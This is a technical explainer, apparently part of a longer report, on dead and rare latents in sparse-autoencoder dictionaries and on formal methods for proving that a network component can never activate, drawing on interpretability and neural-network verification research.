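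This account explains more than nostalgebraist's, because it identifies the direction and shows why it recurs. It is still preliminary, and Anthropic asks readers to treat such notes like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. Training the same dictionary with and without the pre-encoder bias would be a clean test. Anthropic's next training recipe dropped that bias and left fewer than 1% of latents dead, according to the April instalment of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). But the recipe also changed the penalty, the starting weights and the training schedule, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the bias. The improvement also didn't hold at every size. In the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary, which had much the same form, 65% of latents were dead.

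Agreement between random seeds is weaker evidence than it looks, because changing the seed changes only the dictionary's random starting weights and perhaps the order of the data. The model, the text, the penalty and the pre-encoder bias stay the same, and anything that follows from those will appear in both runs. Nanda's inference was partly right, since the shared direction did reflect which of the transformer's neurons barely activate. But that is not a concept the transformer represents, and the latents aligned with that direction because of how the dictionary was trained.

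To rule out this kind of agreement, researchers have to vary what a new seed leaves unchanged. Bricken and colleagues did this for ordinary latents by training a dictionary on a transformer with randomised weights, which had learned nothing. Many of the dictionary's latents still responded to a single token, and did so more consistently than those from the trained transformer. Patterns in the text alone can evidently produce such latents, so a consistent response does not prove that the model learned the corresponding concept.

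### Silent before training starts

In the AlphaFold3 dictionary, 72% of latents were dead. Simon and colleagues traced most of those deaths to the geometry of the activations before the first training step. The sparsity penalty can't explain them, because this was a TopK dictionary with no such penalty.

In some layers, a few entries of the activation vector are large and nearly constant on every input. Suppose one entry is always about 1,000 while the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. If a latent's random starting weight on the large entry is 0.01, that entry adds 10 to the pre-activation, and the latent activates on every input. If the weight is −0.01, the entry subtracts 10, and the latent almost never activates because the other entries rarely add enough to offset it. Only latents with a weight very close to zero on the large entry respond to what the input contains.

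The general version splits each activation vector into its mean over all inputs, $\mu$, and the deviation from that mean. The biases are zero at the start, so the pre-activation is

$$z_i = \underbrace{w_i \cdot \mu}_{\text{shift}} + \underbrace{w_i \cdot (x - \mu)}_{\text{signal}}$$

The shift is the same for every input, and only the signal varies. Simon and colleagues measure their relative size with

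$$\gamma = \frac{\lVert \mu \rVert}{\lVert \sigma \rVert}$$

where $\sigma$ lists the standard deviation of each entry. From $\gamma$ alone they derive the share of latents that will be silent at the start, in three steps.

1. The encoder direction $w_i$ is a random vector of length 1 in a space of $d$ dimensions. Across latents, the shift therefore follows an approximately normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\lVert\mu\rVert/\sqrt{d}$. The signal is also roughly normal, with standard deviation $\lVert\sigma\rVert/\sqrt{d}$.
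2. In a sample of $N$ inputs, the largest signal is typically about $C$ standard deviations, where $C$ is the value that a normal variable exceeds once in $N$ draws. For $N = 100{,}000$, $C$ is about 4.26. A latent stays silent on the whole sample if its shift is more negative than $-C\lVert\sigma\rVert/\sqrt{d}$.
3. Dividing this threshold by the standard deviation of the shift cancels $\sqrt{d}$ and leaves $-C/\gamma$.

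The result is

$$P(\text{dead-by-ReLU}) = \Phi\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right)$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $t$. A TopK dictionary sets a higher bar, because a latent also has to rank among the $k$ largest of $n$ on at least one input. When $\gamma$ is large, nearly the same $k$ latents have the largest pre-activations on every input, and the share that never ranks among them is approximately

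$$P(\text{dead-by-TopK}) \approx \Phi\left(t_k - \frac{C}{\gamma}\right), \qquad t_k = \Phi^{-1}\left(1 - \frac{k}{n}\right)$$

Simon and colleagues mostly used 8,192 latents with $k = 64$, which gives $t_k = 2.42$.

| $\gamma$ | Never above zero | Never in the top 64 of 8,192 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | (approximation unreliable) |
| 5 | 20% | 94% |
| 15 | 39% | 98% |
| Very large | 50% | 99.2% |

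The last column includes the latents in the middle one, since a latent that is never above zero can't exceed the higher threshold either. The middle column levels off at 50% because a random direction is as likely to point toward the mean as away from it. AlphaFold3's activations have a $\gamma$ of about 15, and about 98% of its latents were indeed silent before training.

A larger sample barely changes these figures. With $\gamma = 15$, the formula gives 42% dead by ReLU on a thousand inputs and 38% on a million. If the dead latents were detectors for rare concepts, a thousand times more data should activate many more of them. The change in the dead count with sample size is therefore a clue to the cause, and it is easy to get. Inputs like those in the sample would almost never activate the latents that the formula counts as dead. A very unusual input could still activate one, but the activation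 would not mean much because the latent's direction is random.

Simon and colleagues tested the formula on artificial data in which they could set $\gamma$ directly. The number of dead latents rose steadily with $\gamma$, whether they increased it by raising the mean or by shrinking the variation around it. They then measured 454 layers from 19 models of language, images, proteins and genomes. The rank correlation between $\gamma$ and the share of dead latents was 0.82 for death by ReLU and 0.89 for death by TopK, where 1 would mean that both put the layers in the same order.

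The formula makes errors because it assumes that signals follow a normal distribution, and some layers produce far more extreme values. In one layer of the protein model ESM3, the largest signal was typically 8 standard deviations instead of the expected 4.3, so some latents that the formula counted as dead did activate. Before measuring $\gamma$, Simon and colleagues rescale each token's vector to a common size. Without that step, the correlation within one vision model was negative.

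### Why training revives these latents so slowly

Although a silent latent can't change, Simon and colleagues found two ways that changes around it can make it fire again without any special method.

A latent that is positive but never in the top $k$ revives when the active latents above it shrink. In the artificial data with $\gamma = 20$, this took about 200,000 training steps. A latent whose pre-activation is always negative can revive only if the shared bias $b$ changes. The dictionary subtracts $b$ from every input, so the shift in the latent's pre-activation is $w_i \cdot (\mu - b)$, which disappears as $b$ approaches $\mu$. When Simon and colleagues froze the bias, these latents stayed dead for the whole run.

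The bias learns slowly when the mean is large. A small change in an encoder weight has a large effect because the weight multiplies a large input, whereas the effect of a change in the bias doesn't depend on the size of the input. The active latents therefore learn to reconstruct the mean before the bias does, which removes most of the error that would otherwise have moved the bias towards the mean. With $\gamma$ at 5 or below, the bias covered about 99% of the distance to the mean within 200,000 steps. With $\gamma$ at 30 or above, it had covered only 50–70% after 2 million steps, and 75–90% of the latents were still dead.

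The size of the mean matters separately from $\gamma$. AlphaFold3 and one layer of ESM3 have nearly the same $\gamma$ and started with nearly the same share of dead latents, but AlphaFold3's mean is 160 times larger. After the same amount of training, some of the dead ESM3 latents had revived, but almost none of the AlphaFold3 ones had.

The number of dead latents can also stay steady while many latents die and revive. As the active latents shrink, some drop below zero and die. At $\gamma = 20$ these new deaths offset about half of the revivals, and at $\gamma = 30$ they offset nearly all of them. Two snapshots with the same number of dead latents may therefore differ considerably in which latents are dead, so an auditor has to track a latent individually to know its history.

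### Removing the offset

If the mean causes latents to die, subtracting it beforehand should prevent the deaths. Simon and colleagues did this by starting the shared bias at the centre of the activations instead of at zero. Before any training, 83% of the ESM3 latents were dead without centring and almost none were dead with it. On AlphaFold3, centring cut the dead share from 98% to less than 5%. Neither comparison used a revival method. This is strong evidence that the mean causes the deaths, because centring removes the shift and adds nothing else that could help a latent.

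The new latents were also useful. Simon and colleagues checked how many of 187 known biological concepts each ESM3 dictionary captured with at least one latent. A centred dictionary with 2,048 latents captured 100, while an uncentred one with 8,192 captured 73. So the silent latents in the uncentred dictionary were unused capacity that a better starting point put to use, rather than representations of biological concepts missing from the data.

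The choice of centre can matter as much as centring. In some models, a few tokens have very large activation vectors, which pull the average away from most of the others. In one layer of the language model ModernBERT, 55% of latents were dead at the start without centring and 89% after subtracting the average. Subtracting the geometric median, which a few extreme vectors can't move far, left none dead. Large offsets therefore occur in some language models as well as in biology and vision models, although GPT-2's $\gamma$ is below 1.

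Centring the activations of Evo1, a model of genomes, reduced the share of latents that were dead at the start only from 96% to 73%, and about 58% were still dead after training. Evo1's activation vectors have 4,096 dimensions, but four directions account for 99% of their variation. The pre-activations of latents that happen to line up with those four directions vary much more than those of other latents, so these latents take nearly all the top places. Rescaling the activations so that every direction varied equally brought the dead share to zero.

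An offset also can't explain how the 2023 cluster began. Bricken and colleagues initialised their bias at the geometric median, so an offset should have silenced few latents at the outset. Their latents died during training, under the sparsity penalty. An offset might have contributed to the 65% in the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary, since the published equations include no centring step, but finding out would require measuring $\gamma$ at that layer.

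### What revival does to a latent's meaning

Developers usually intervene to revive dead latents rather than waiting for them to start firing again. Their methods differ in what they do to a latent's old direction, which affects what an auditor can infer from a latent in the finished dictionary.

*Resampling* replaces the latent's old direction entirely. Four times during training, Bricken and colleagues listed the latents that had not fired in the previous 12,500 steps, or about 100 million activation vectors. For each one they drew an input at random, favouring inputs that the dictionary reconstructed badly, and pointed both the encoder and the decoder at that input's activation vector. They made the new encoder weights small so that the latent would at first respond only weakly. If the latent stops firing again straight away, its direction is still close to that of an activation vector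 the model produced. This doesn't show that the latent detects a recurring pattern, since the input may have been a one-off.

*Ghost gradients* keep dead latents and train them to reproduce the error left by the live ones. In the January instalment of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Jermyn and Templeton describe running the dictionary a second time with only its dead latents, which they define as those silent for 2 million tokens. In this second run, they replaced the ReLU with an exponential function, which is positive and has a nonzero slope even where the pre-activation is negative. The method often left no dead latents, but it roughly doubled the computation and later made little difference on larger models. Simon and colleagues found that it didn't fix deaths from a large offset. They suspect this is because the exponential's slope is only about 0.00005 at a pre-activation of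 −10.

*AuxK*, from Gao and colleagues, follows the same idea at about a tenth of the extra cost. It selects the dead latents with the largest pre-activations, typically 512 of them, and adds a small loss term for how well they reconstruct the remaining error $e$:

$$L_{\text{total}} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \alpha \lVert e - \hat{e} \rVert^2, \qquad \alpha \approx \tfrac{1}{32}$$

Here $\hat{e}$ is the reconstruction of the error from the selected latents. Together with the parallel starting directions, AuxK left only 7% of latents dead in a dictionary with 16 million latents for GPT-4. Simon and colleagues found that AuxK doesn't directly help latents whose pre-activations are always negative, because it applies a ReLU to the pre-activations first. It mainly stops other latents' pre-activations from becoming always negative. That was enough when $\gamma$ was between 10 and 20, but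 it made little difference at 30 and above.

Suppose a latent is dead halfway through training, gets revived, and ends up responding to chess openings. It learned to respond to them after it was revived, because the other latents were reconstructing chess text badly, so it had not been a dormant chess detector all along. It needs the same checks as any other latent, and perhaps stricter ones, because the error it learned from can contain noise as well as structure. Gao and colleagues suspect that some of the activity their dictionaries failed to reconstruct is noise.

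Newer recipes try to prevent silent latents from the start of training. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Conerly and colleagues set each latent's starting bias so that about 10,000 latents activate on each input, and add a tiny penalty for not activating. The penalty gives silent latents a gradient, so their weights no longer stay at their random starting values. But each input on which a latent is silent should pull its encoder slightly towards that input's activation vector. Latents that stay silent on nearly every input should therefore all drift towards the average activation vector. If so, silent latents from different seeds would again point the same way because of the training recipe.

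## Can a silent or missing latent tell us what the model knows?

Training can explain most silent latents, but some could still detect concepts that never came up in the sample. To test this, we need to know how common a concept has to be before a dictionary has a latent for it.

### The London boroughs

Templeton and colleagues tested whether their three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet had latents for particular concepts. For each concept, they gave the model a short prompt naming it and recorded the five latents that activated most strongly on the last token. Claude then described what each latent responds to, and a person judged whether any description singled out the concept. The model could list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them, but the largest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of the boroughs.

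Whether a concept had a latent was closely tied to how often it appeared in text. Templeton and colleagues took 100–200 concepts from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods) and counted their names in a stand-in for the dictionaries' training data. In all three dictionaries, a concept became more than 50% likely to have a latent at a frequency slightly below

$$\frac{1}{\text{number of live latents}}$$

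where a live latent is one that activated at least once in the 10-million-token test. The largest dictionary had about 12 million live latents, so its threshold was roughly one mention per 12 million tokens. By the same rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion live latents. If only 35% of latents were live, as in the largest dictionary, that would take nearly 3 billion latents in total.

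A silent latent could be a working detector, because a latent that activates once in a billion tokens has a 99% chance of staying silent for 10 million. Even a detector for a concept at the largest dictionary's threshold would look dead in 43% of 10-million-token tests, assuming it activates once per mention. An auditor could check for such detectors by prompting the model with thousands of rare concepts and recording whether any "dead" latents activate. If one responded only to a single borough, the rare-concept hypothesis would be true of that latent. Nobody seems to have published this check for the dead latents of a large dictionary.

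On the other hand, the model may know a concept that has no latent, as the missing boroughs show. Templeton and colleagues point out that several latents can together specify a concept. For example, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would pick out New York City.

In Anthropic's July 2024 *Circuits Updates*, Chris Olah estimated how many features the dictionaries might be missing. They had latents for some San Francisco neighbourhoods, but Claude also knew about small coffee shops and street intersections. Olah reasoned that each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such places, so there were at least a hundred times more features to find. He called these rare features a kind of "dark matter" and thought the rarest might be effectively impossible to resolve.

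### Silent while the concept is present

Even when a concept has a latent, the latent may not activate on text about that concept. The same Anthropic update describes an attempt to measure how often this happens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated 160,000 snippets of text, about 20 million tokens, for their relevance to four concepts. That was too little text to measure the latent for the Golden Gate Bridge. The other three latents did not activate on some of the relevant text, perhaps partly because several latents share a broad topic.

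Small changes in wording can also stop a latent from activating. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) recorded which latents were active on a noun such as "shovel", then added adjectives in front of it. Some of those latents stopped activating, even though a yellow shovel is still a shovel. In a TopK dictionary this is partly unavoidable, since any newly active latent has to displace another.

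### What the dictionary fails to reconstruct

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, use Olah's term for the whole reconstruction error, which is broader than a set of rare concepts. They split it into two parts:

$$x - \hat{x} = \underbrace{Bx}_{\text{linear error}} + \underbrace{r(x)}_{\text{nonlinear error}}$$

Here $B$ is the matrix that best predicts the error from the activation vector $x$. A missing latent should contribute mainly to the linear part of the error. If no latent represents a concept whose direction $u$ has length 1 and is nearly at right angles to everything else, the error contains $(u \cdot x)\,u$, which is linear in $x$.

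Engels and colleagues tested this on dictionaries for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, using about 247,000 tokens. The linear part accounted for 15% to 72% of the variation in the error, depending on the dictionary. The size of the error was even easier to predict, so an auditor can often tell from the activations alone where a dictionary will do badly. Larger dictionaries mostly did badly on the same tokens as smaller ones.

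In the middle layers, the nonlinear part stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew, as long as the number of active latents per token was about the same. New dictionaries trained on the nonlinear part also reconstructed their target less well than those trained on the linear part, and their latents were harder to interpret. Engels and colleagues therefore suspect that most of the latents still to be learned are in the linear part, and that larger dictionaries won't remove the nonlinear part.

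The error also worsens the model's predictions. According to *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025), when Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from their 16-million-latent dictionary, its predictions were only as good as those of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

We can learn little about very rare concepts from average error. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens would probably be absent from a sample of 247,000 tokens, so it would contribute nothing to the measured error. The error could therefore be small on ordinary text but large on text that mentions the concept.

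### Where a larger dictionary spends its latents

The estimate of a billion live latents assumes that larger dictionaries will keep adding latents for rarer concepts. But the extra latents can also split common concepts into finer ones. Templeton and colleagues found one latent for San Francisco in their smallest dictionary, two in the middle-sized one and eleven more specific latents in the largest.

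Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, model this as a problem of allocation. Suppose feature $i$ is present in a share $p_i$ of the data, and $L_i(n_i)$ is the loss that remains on it when the dictionary gives it $n_i$ latents. Training then tries to minimise

$$\sum_i p_i\, L_i(n_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i n_i = N$$

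If one latent is enough for each feature, the best solution for a dictionary with $N$ latents is to cover the $N$ most common features. But some features may be manifolds, meaning they vary continuously, like the points on a circle. A dictionary can keep lowering its loss on a circle by covering it with more latents, each active on a shorter arc.

Michaud and colleagues assume that $p_i$ falls off as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$ and that each loss falls off as $n_i^{-\beta}$. When $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, the number of features that get at least one latent grows only as

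$$D(N) \propto N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.2$, for instance, a dictionary ten times larger would find only 6.3 times as many features. In one simulation where only the most common feature was a manifold, a dictionary with 100 million latents still found only 3 million features.

Michaud and colleagues don't know whether real dictionaries behave this way. When they trained small dictionaries on artificial manifolds whose points also varied in their distance from the centre, adding latents soon stopped reducing the loss. The Claude 3 Sonnet results also give some evidence against the worst case. If common manifolds had been absorbing most of the new latents, the threshold for having a latent should have fallen more slowly than the number of live latents grew. Instead, it fell about as fast as that number grew, from about 1 million live latents to 12 million.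 But this evidence covers only concepts with single-word names, and larger dictionaries could behave differently.

Even a dictionary with enough latents for every feature can miss the rare ones. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial data from 3,200 known features, the rarest of which appeared about once in 300,000 samples. They then trained dictionaries of four designs, each with 3,200 latents. All four accounted for 71% of the variance in the data, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three only 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common. A good reconstruction score is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary covers what the model represents.

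### Dictionaries trained for rare concepts

Researchers can change a dictionary's training text instead of enlarging the dictionary. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) used 9,200 tokens of physics papers to retrieve 13.9 million tokens of related web text, then continued training an existing dictionary on that text. Its latents then covered more of the rare physics vocabulary than those of the same dictionary trained further on general text. They counted a word as covered if it was among the ten words that a latent's direction most promotes in the model's output, which doesn't prove that the latent detects the concept.

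They also tried a loss that gives more weight to badly reconstructed examples:

$$\tilde{L}(t) = \frac{1}{t}\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\,t L_i}\right)$$

When $t$ is near zero, the new loss is close to the ordinary average, and when $t$ is very large, it approaches the largest single loss. Suppose 999 examples have a loss of 1 and one rare example has a loss of 10. The rare example barely changes the average, which is 1.009, but with $t = 1$ the new loss is 3.2. Dictionaries trained this way detected more rare concepts, but each latent gave somewhat less precise control over a concept.

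*Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (2025) leaves the original dictionary unchanged and trains a second one on the original's reconstruction error in the chosen domain. The second dictionary therefore picks up only concepts that the first failed to reconstruct fully.

The text used to train a dictionary can matter for safety. *Resurrecting the Salmon* reports that Kissane and colleagues found no latents for refusing requests in dictionaries trained on pretraining text, but did find them in those trained on chat data. An auditor who relied on the first kind would have found no sign of refusal. But all these methods require someone to name the domain in advance, which an auditor looking for an unknown trigger can't do.

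### Do rare latents recur across seeds?

If a latent reflects something in the model, we might expect a dictionary trained from another seed to find it again. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) paired the latents of two dictionaries to maximise their overall similarity, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Only 42% of latents were shared for Pythia 160M, a small open model, and 30% for Llama 3 8B. Across nine Pythia dictionaries, about 35% of latents appeared in only one.

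Paulo and Belrose also related recurrence to how often each latent activated over 10 million tokens. The rarest latents were the ones that no other dictionary shared. Rare latents might be artefacts, but there are at least two other explanations for this pattern.

One reason a latent may be missing is that training provides too few examples of rare concepts. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared dictionaries trained on different amounts of data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For Gemma 2 2B, 2% of latents closely matched the reference after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million. A concept that comes up once in 10 million tokens would appear about five times in 50 million, so a latent for it could easily fail to recur across dictionaries even if the model represents the concept.

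The other is that different dictionaries may describe the same activity with different latents. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2 in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. The latents that almost never recurred from one dictionary to another had little effect on the model's predictions when removed, and many responded to fragments of words. But together they spanned much the same subspace in every dictionary. These latents activated on about one token in 550, so the finding may not extend to latents thousands of times rarer.

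In tests where the true features are known, recurrence across seeds is a fairly good guide to them. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) compared five designs on artificial data. The design that recovered the features best scored 0.98 for both recovery and consistency, while the worst scored 0.17 for recovery and 0.05 for consistency. But the features in the data were apparently all equally common.

Recurrence can also be misleading, as the ultralow-density cluster showed. But the cluster's latents shared only their encoder direction. Anthropic describes their decoder directions as indistinguishable from random, so they would have failed Paulo and Belrose's test. A rare latent that passes the test is a better candidate for something the model represents, but one that fails could be an artefact or a real detector with too little data. Latents that never activated would mostly fail if they still have their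 random starting directions. Nobody appears to have run the test on them separately.

### Dictionaries for networks that have learned nothing

Bricken and colleagues found that latents can respond consistently even when the transformer has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on larger models in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, training dictionaries on Pythia models and on copies with random weights. A language model described each latent from examples, then used the description to judge which highlighted tokens had activated it. In many settings, its judgments scored similarly for trained and random networks, especially at larger sizes.

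However, latents in the random networks mostly responded to one or a few tokens, whatever the layer, while those in the trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers.

Rare latents are especially weak evidence of what a model knows. A latent that activates only on the name of one London borough could come from a random network, since the name's vector can stay recognisable even after passing through random layers. The latent would be better evidence if it also activated on descriptions of the borough that don't name it. Heap and colleagues scored 100 randomly chosen latents per dictionary and did not single out rare ones. Their method can't score a silent latent, because no text activates it. An auditor could still train a dictionary on a copy of the model with random weights and compare the number of silent latents in the two dictionaries. Similar numbers would suggest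 that silence doesn't depend on what the model has learned.

### Removing the directions and retraining

A third test removes part of the model's activity and checks whether the suspicious latents reappear in a dictionary trained on the rest. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, used it on dense latents, which activate on more than 10% of tokens and which some researchers had suspected were training artefacts. They set Gemma 2 2B's activations to zero within the subspace spanned by a dictionary's dense latents, then trained a new dictionary on what remained. Very few dense latents appeared. Many more appeared when they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary latents. If the training procedure produced dense latents regardless of the data, they should have reappeared in both cases.

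The closest thing to this test for rare latents is in *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper*, where Nanda tried to keep the encoder away from the ultralow cluster's direction. It wasn't quite the same test, because Nanda constrained the dictionary and left the model's activations intact. Nobody seems to have published the full test for rare latents.

This test would be harder to run than the original. Gemma 2 2B's residual stream has only 2,304 dimensions, so the directions of a few thousand rare latents could span all of it, and removing them all would leave nothing to train on. An auditor would have to remove a small group at a time. The result would also be hard to interpret, because many rare latents fail to return in a new dictionary even when nothing has been removed. The auditor would therefore need to compare several dictionaries retrained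 with the directions removed against several retrained without removal.

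## Can a component be shown to be unable to activate, or be made to?

An auditor can sometimes prove from the weights that a component cannot activate, but no sample of text can establish this. If no proof works, the auditor can search for an input that activates the component or switch it on directly.

### A bound from the weights

The earlier example of an unreachable neuron, with a bias of −12, is one case of a general bound. If a ReLU neuron has input weights $w$ and bias $b$, and its input $x$ always has length $R$, then

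$$w\cdot x + b \;\le\; R\,\lVert w\rVert + b$$

The two sides are equal only when $x$ points exactly along $w$. If the right-hand side is negative, the neuron is unreachable.

Layer normalisation gives a vector of $d$ entries the length $\sqrt{d}$, because it subtracts the mean of the entries and divides by their standard deviation, which makes their squares add up to $d$. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses this identity in its proofs about attention. In a model of width 4,096, the length $R$ is $\sqrt{4{,}096} = 64$. If a neuron there has weights of length 0.5 and a bias of −2, the bound is $64 \times 0.5 - 2 = +30$. A positive bound doesn't rule out activation, and the bias would have to be below −32 to make it negative.

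The bound is weak because the worst case is unlike a typical case. If $x$ pointed in a random direction, $w \cdot x$ would have a standard deviation of only 0.5. A neuron with a bias of −2 would then activate on about one vector in 32,000, and one with a bias of −5 on fewer than one in $10^{22}$. The second neuron would not activate in any sample of random vectors that anyone could collect, yet its bound is still +27. Real activation vectors are not random, but the example shows that a neuron can never activate in practice even though the bound doesn't prove that it can't.

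Most models also multiply each normalised entry by a learned gain $\gamma$, and some add an offset $\beta$. The bound then becomes

$$\sqrt{d}\,\lVert w \odot \gamma \rVert + w\cdot\beta + b$$

Many current models leave out the offset and the bias, so only the first term remains. That term is positive for any neuron with non-zero weights, so this method cannot prove such a neuron unreachable.

The bound doesn't apply when nothing fixes the length of $x$, as with a dictionary that reads the residual stream before normalisation. Using the longest vector in a sample as $R$ doesn't solve the problem, because another input could produce a longer one. If the dictionary rescales every vector to a common length before encoding it, the bound applies.

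### Tighter bounds

The bound allows every vector of length $R$, including many that no text produces. Verification tools are designed to exclude these vectors by tracing the permitted inputs through the earlier layers.

Interval propagation needs the least computation. It computes a lower and an upper limit for each unit from the limits of the units before it, but ignores how those units depend on each other, so its limits can be too loose. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives an example with two inputs between −1 and 1. One unit computes $x_1 + x_2$, another computes $x_1 - x_2$, and a third adds the two results. The third unit's value is $2x_1$, which is at most 2, but interval propagation gives an upper limit of 4. If a ReLU neuron took that sum as input with a bias of −3, it would be unreachable,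 since its pre-activation could not exceed −1. Interval propagation would only show that the pre-activation is at most +1.

Interval propagation can give a looser limit than the simple length bound when the input is a normalised vector. In a model of width 4,096, a single entry can reach almost 64, but only if all the others are close to zero. Interval propagation allows every entry to reach 64 at once. If the neuron with weights of length 0.5 and a bias of −2 had normally distributed weights, interval propagation would give a limit of roughly 1,600, compared with 30 from the length bound.

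A method called CROWN tracks the dependence by bounding each unit with a linear function of the original inputs. It gets the two-input example exactly right. When a ReLU's pre-activation might have either sign, CROWN bounds the ReLU with one straight line above and another below, which again makes the limits looser than necessary. Both methods are sound, meaning they never certify a false property, but incomplete, because they sometimes return no verdict.

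Complete methods can determine whether a component can activate if they have enough time. They split the problem into two cases, one where an uncertain ReLU is on and one where it is off, and keep splitting until the bounds settle every case. With 100 uncertain neurons there could be $2^{100}$ cases, though good bounds settle many at once.

### Exact answers for small networks

Serra, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability*, asked almost the same question as an auditor, because they wanted to delete neurons without changing what a network computes. They call a neuron "stably inactive" if its output is zero on every valid input, which an auditor would call unreachable. Deleting such a neuron doesn't change the network's output on any of those inputs. They can also merge or remove neurons whose pre-activation is never negative.

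They describe each ReLU with linear constraints and one on-off variable $z$:

$$w\cdot x + b = h - \bar h, \qquad 0 \le h \le Mz, \qquad 0 \le \bar h \le \bar M(1-z), \qquad z \in \{0,1\}$$

Here $h$ is the neuron's output, and $M$ and $\bar M$ are constant upper bounds on $h$ and $\bar h$. If $z=1$, then $\bar h = 0$ and the output equals the pre-activation. If $z=0$, the output is zero and the pre-activation is $-\bar h$, which can't be positive. A mixed-integer solver can maximise a neuron's pre-activation over all valid inputs. If the maximum is zero or less, the neuron is unreachable.

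Solving this separately for every neuron is slow. Serra and colleagues first run the training data and list the neurons that never activated. They then use the solver to find a single input that activates as many of those as possible, remove those neurons from the list, and repeat until the solver proves that no valid input can activate any that remain. The same procedure handles neurons that were always active. On image classifiers for the CIFAR-10 dataset, the procedure was typically 183 times faster than the earlier approach of *Lossless Compression of Deep Neural Networks* (2020).

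Training MNIST digit classifiers with a penalty on the size of the weights made it possible to remove about 20% of their neurons without changing any output. Without the penalty, almost none could be removed. Weight size was a poor guide to which connections could be removed without effect. Some removable connections had weights so large that pruning the smallest weights first would have removed them only after 99% of the others.

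They also tried relying on the training data alone, without a proof. Of the neurons that were always off or always on for the training images, only 0.6% to 1.2% behaved differently on test images. As with text samples, this result doesn't extend to deliberately designed inputs.

### How far proof reaches today

Serra and colleagues report exact results for networks as large as two layers of 800 neurons or five layers of 100. Other researchers prove results about much larger networks, but only by covering far fewer inputs.

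The largest benchmark listed in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) is an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The two small transformers in the ViT benchmark have at most 76,000 parameters, and the tools have to show that the answer for a given image stays the same when each pixel changes by at most 1/255. Zhang and colleagues study the attention patterns of GPT-2 when the token vectors shift slightly. GPT-2 is a language model whose small version has 124 million parameters.

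| Work | Network | Inputs that a proof covers |
|---|---|---|
| Serra and colleagues | 500 to 1,600 neurons | Every possible image of the right size |
| Ladner and colleagues, ViT benchmark | Up to 76,000 parameters | Tiny changes to one image |
| Zhang and colleagues | 124 million parameters | Tiny shifts of one text's token vectors |

The shifts in the last row reach only 3–7% of the way to the nearest different token. The region around a text therefore contains no other text, and a certificate for that region would not rule out a neuron activating when one word changes. Beyond the first layer, Zhang and colleagues also estimate one of their error terms by sampling, so those certificates are weaker than strict proofs.

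To prove that a neuron can't activate, an auditor has to cover every permitted text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, trying all 2.5 billion two-token texts is feasible, but there are about $10^{47}$ texts of ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) notes that any sound checker that can only run the model must, in the worst case, try every permitted text. It proposes restricting the inputs to a set with a compact description, such as a formal grammar. This could work for a model that only reads forms with a few fixed fields, but it wouldn't help with an open-ended chatbot.

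Rounding is another problem, because many tools' results apply to exact arithmetic, while models run on rounded numbers. Ladner and colleagues now put counterexamples that meet the output conditions only to within 0.0001 in a separate category. An upper bound of −0.00001 on a pre-activation therefore gives little assurance that the component can't activate, especially if the deployed model uses low-precision arithmetic.

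### Why exact checking is hard

These limits are partly due to engineering, but the underlying problem is also hard. With unrestricted inputs, a first-layer neuron is easy to check, because some input will activate it if any of its weights is non-zero. Checking a second-layer neuron is already hard. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that deciding whether a ReLU network with one hidden layer can produce a positive output is NP-complete. A proposed input is quick to check, but an algorithm that always quickly found such an input, or showed that none existed, could also be used to solve every other problem in NP quickly. Most computer scientists think no such algorithm exists.

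*Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) reports mistakes in earlier proofs that network verification is NP-complete, though the conclusion was right. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) shows that verification remains NP-complete even for networks only four units wide. These results concern the worst case, so it may still be easy to determine whether a particular neuron can activate.

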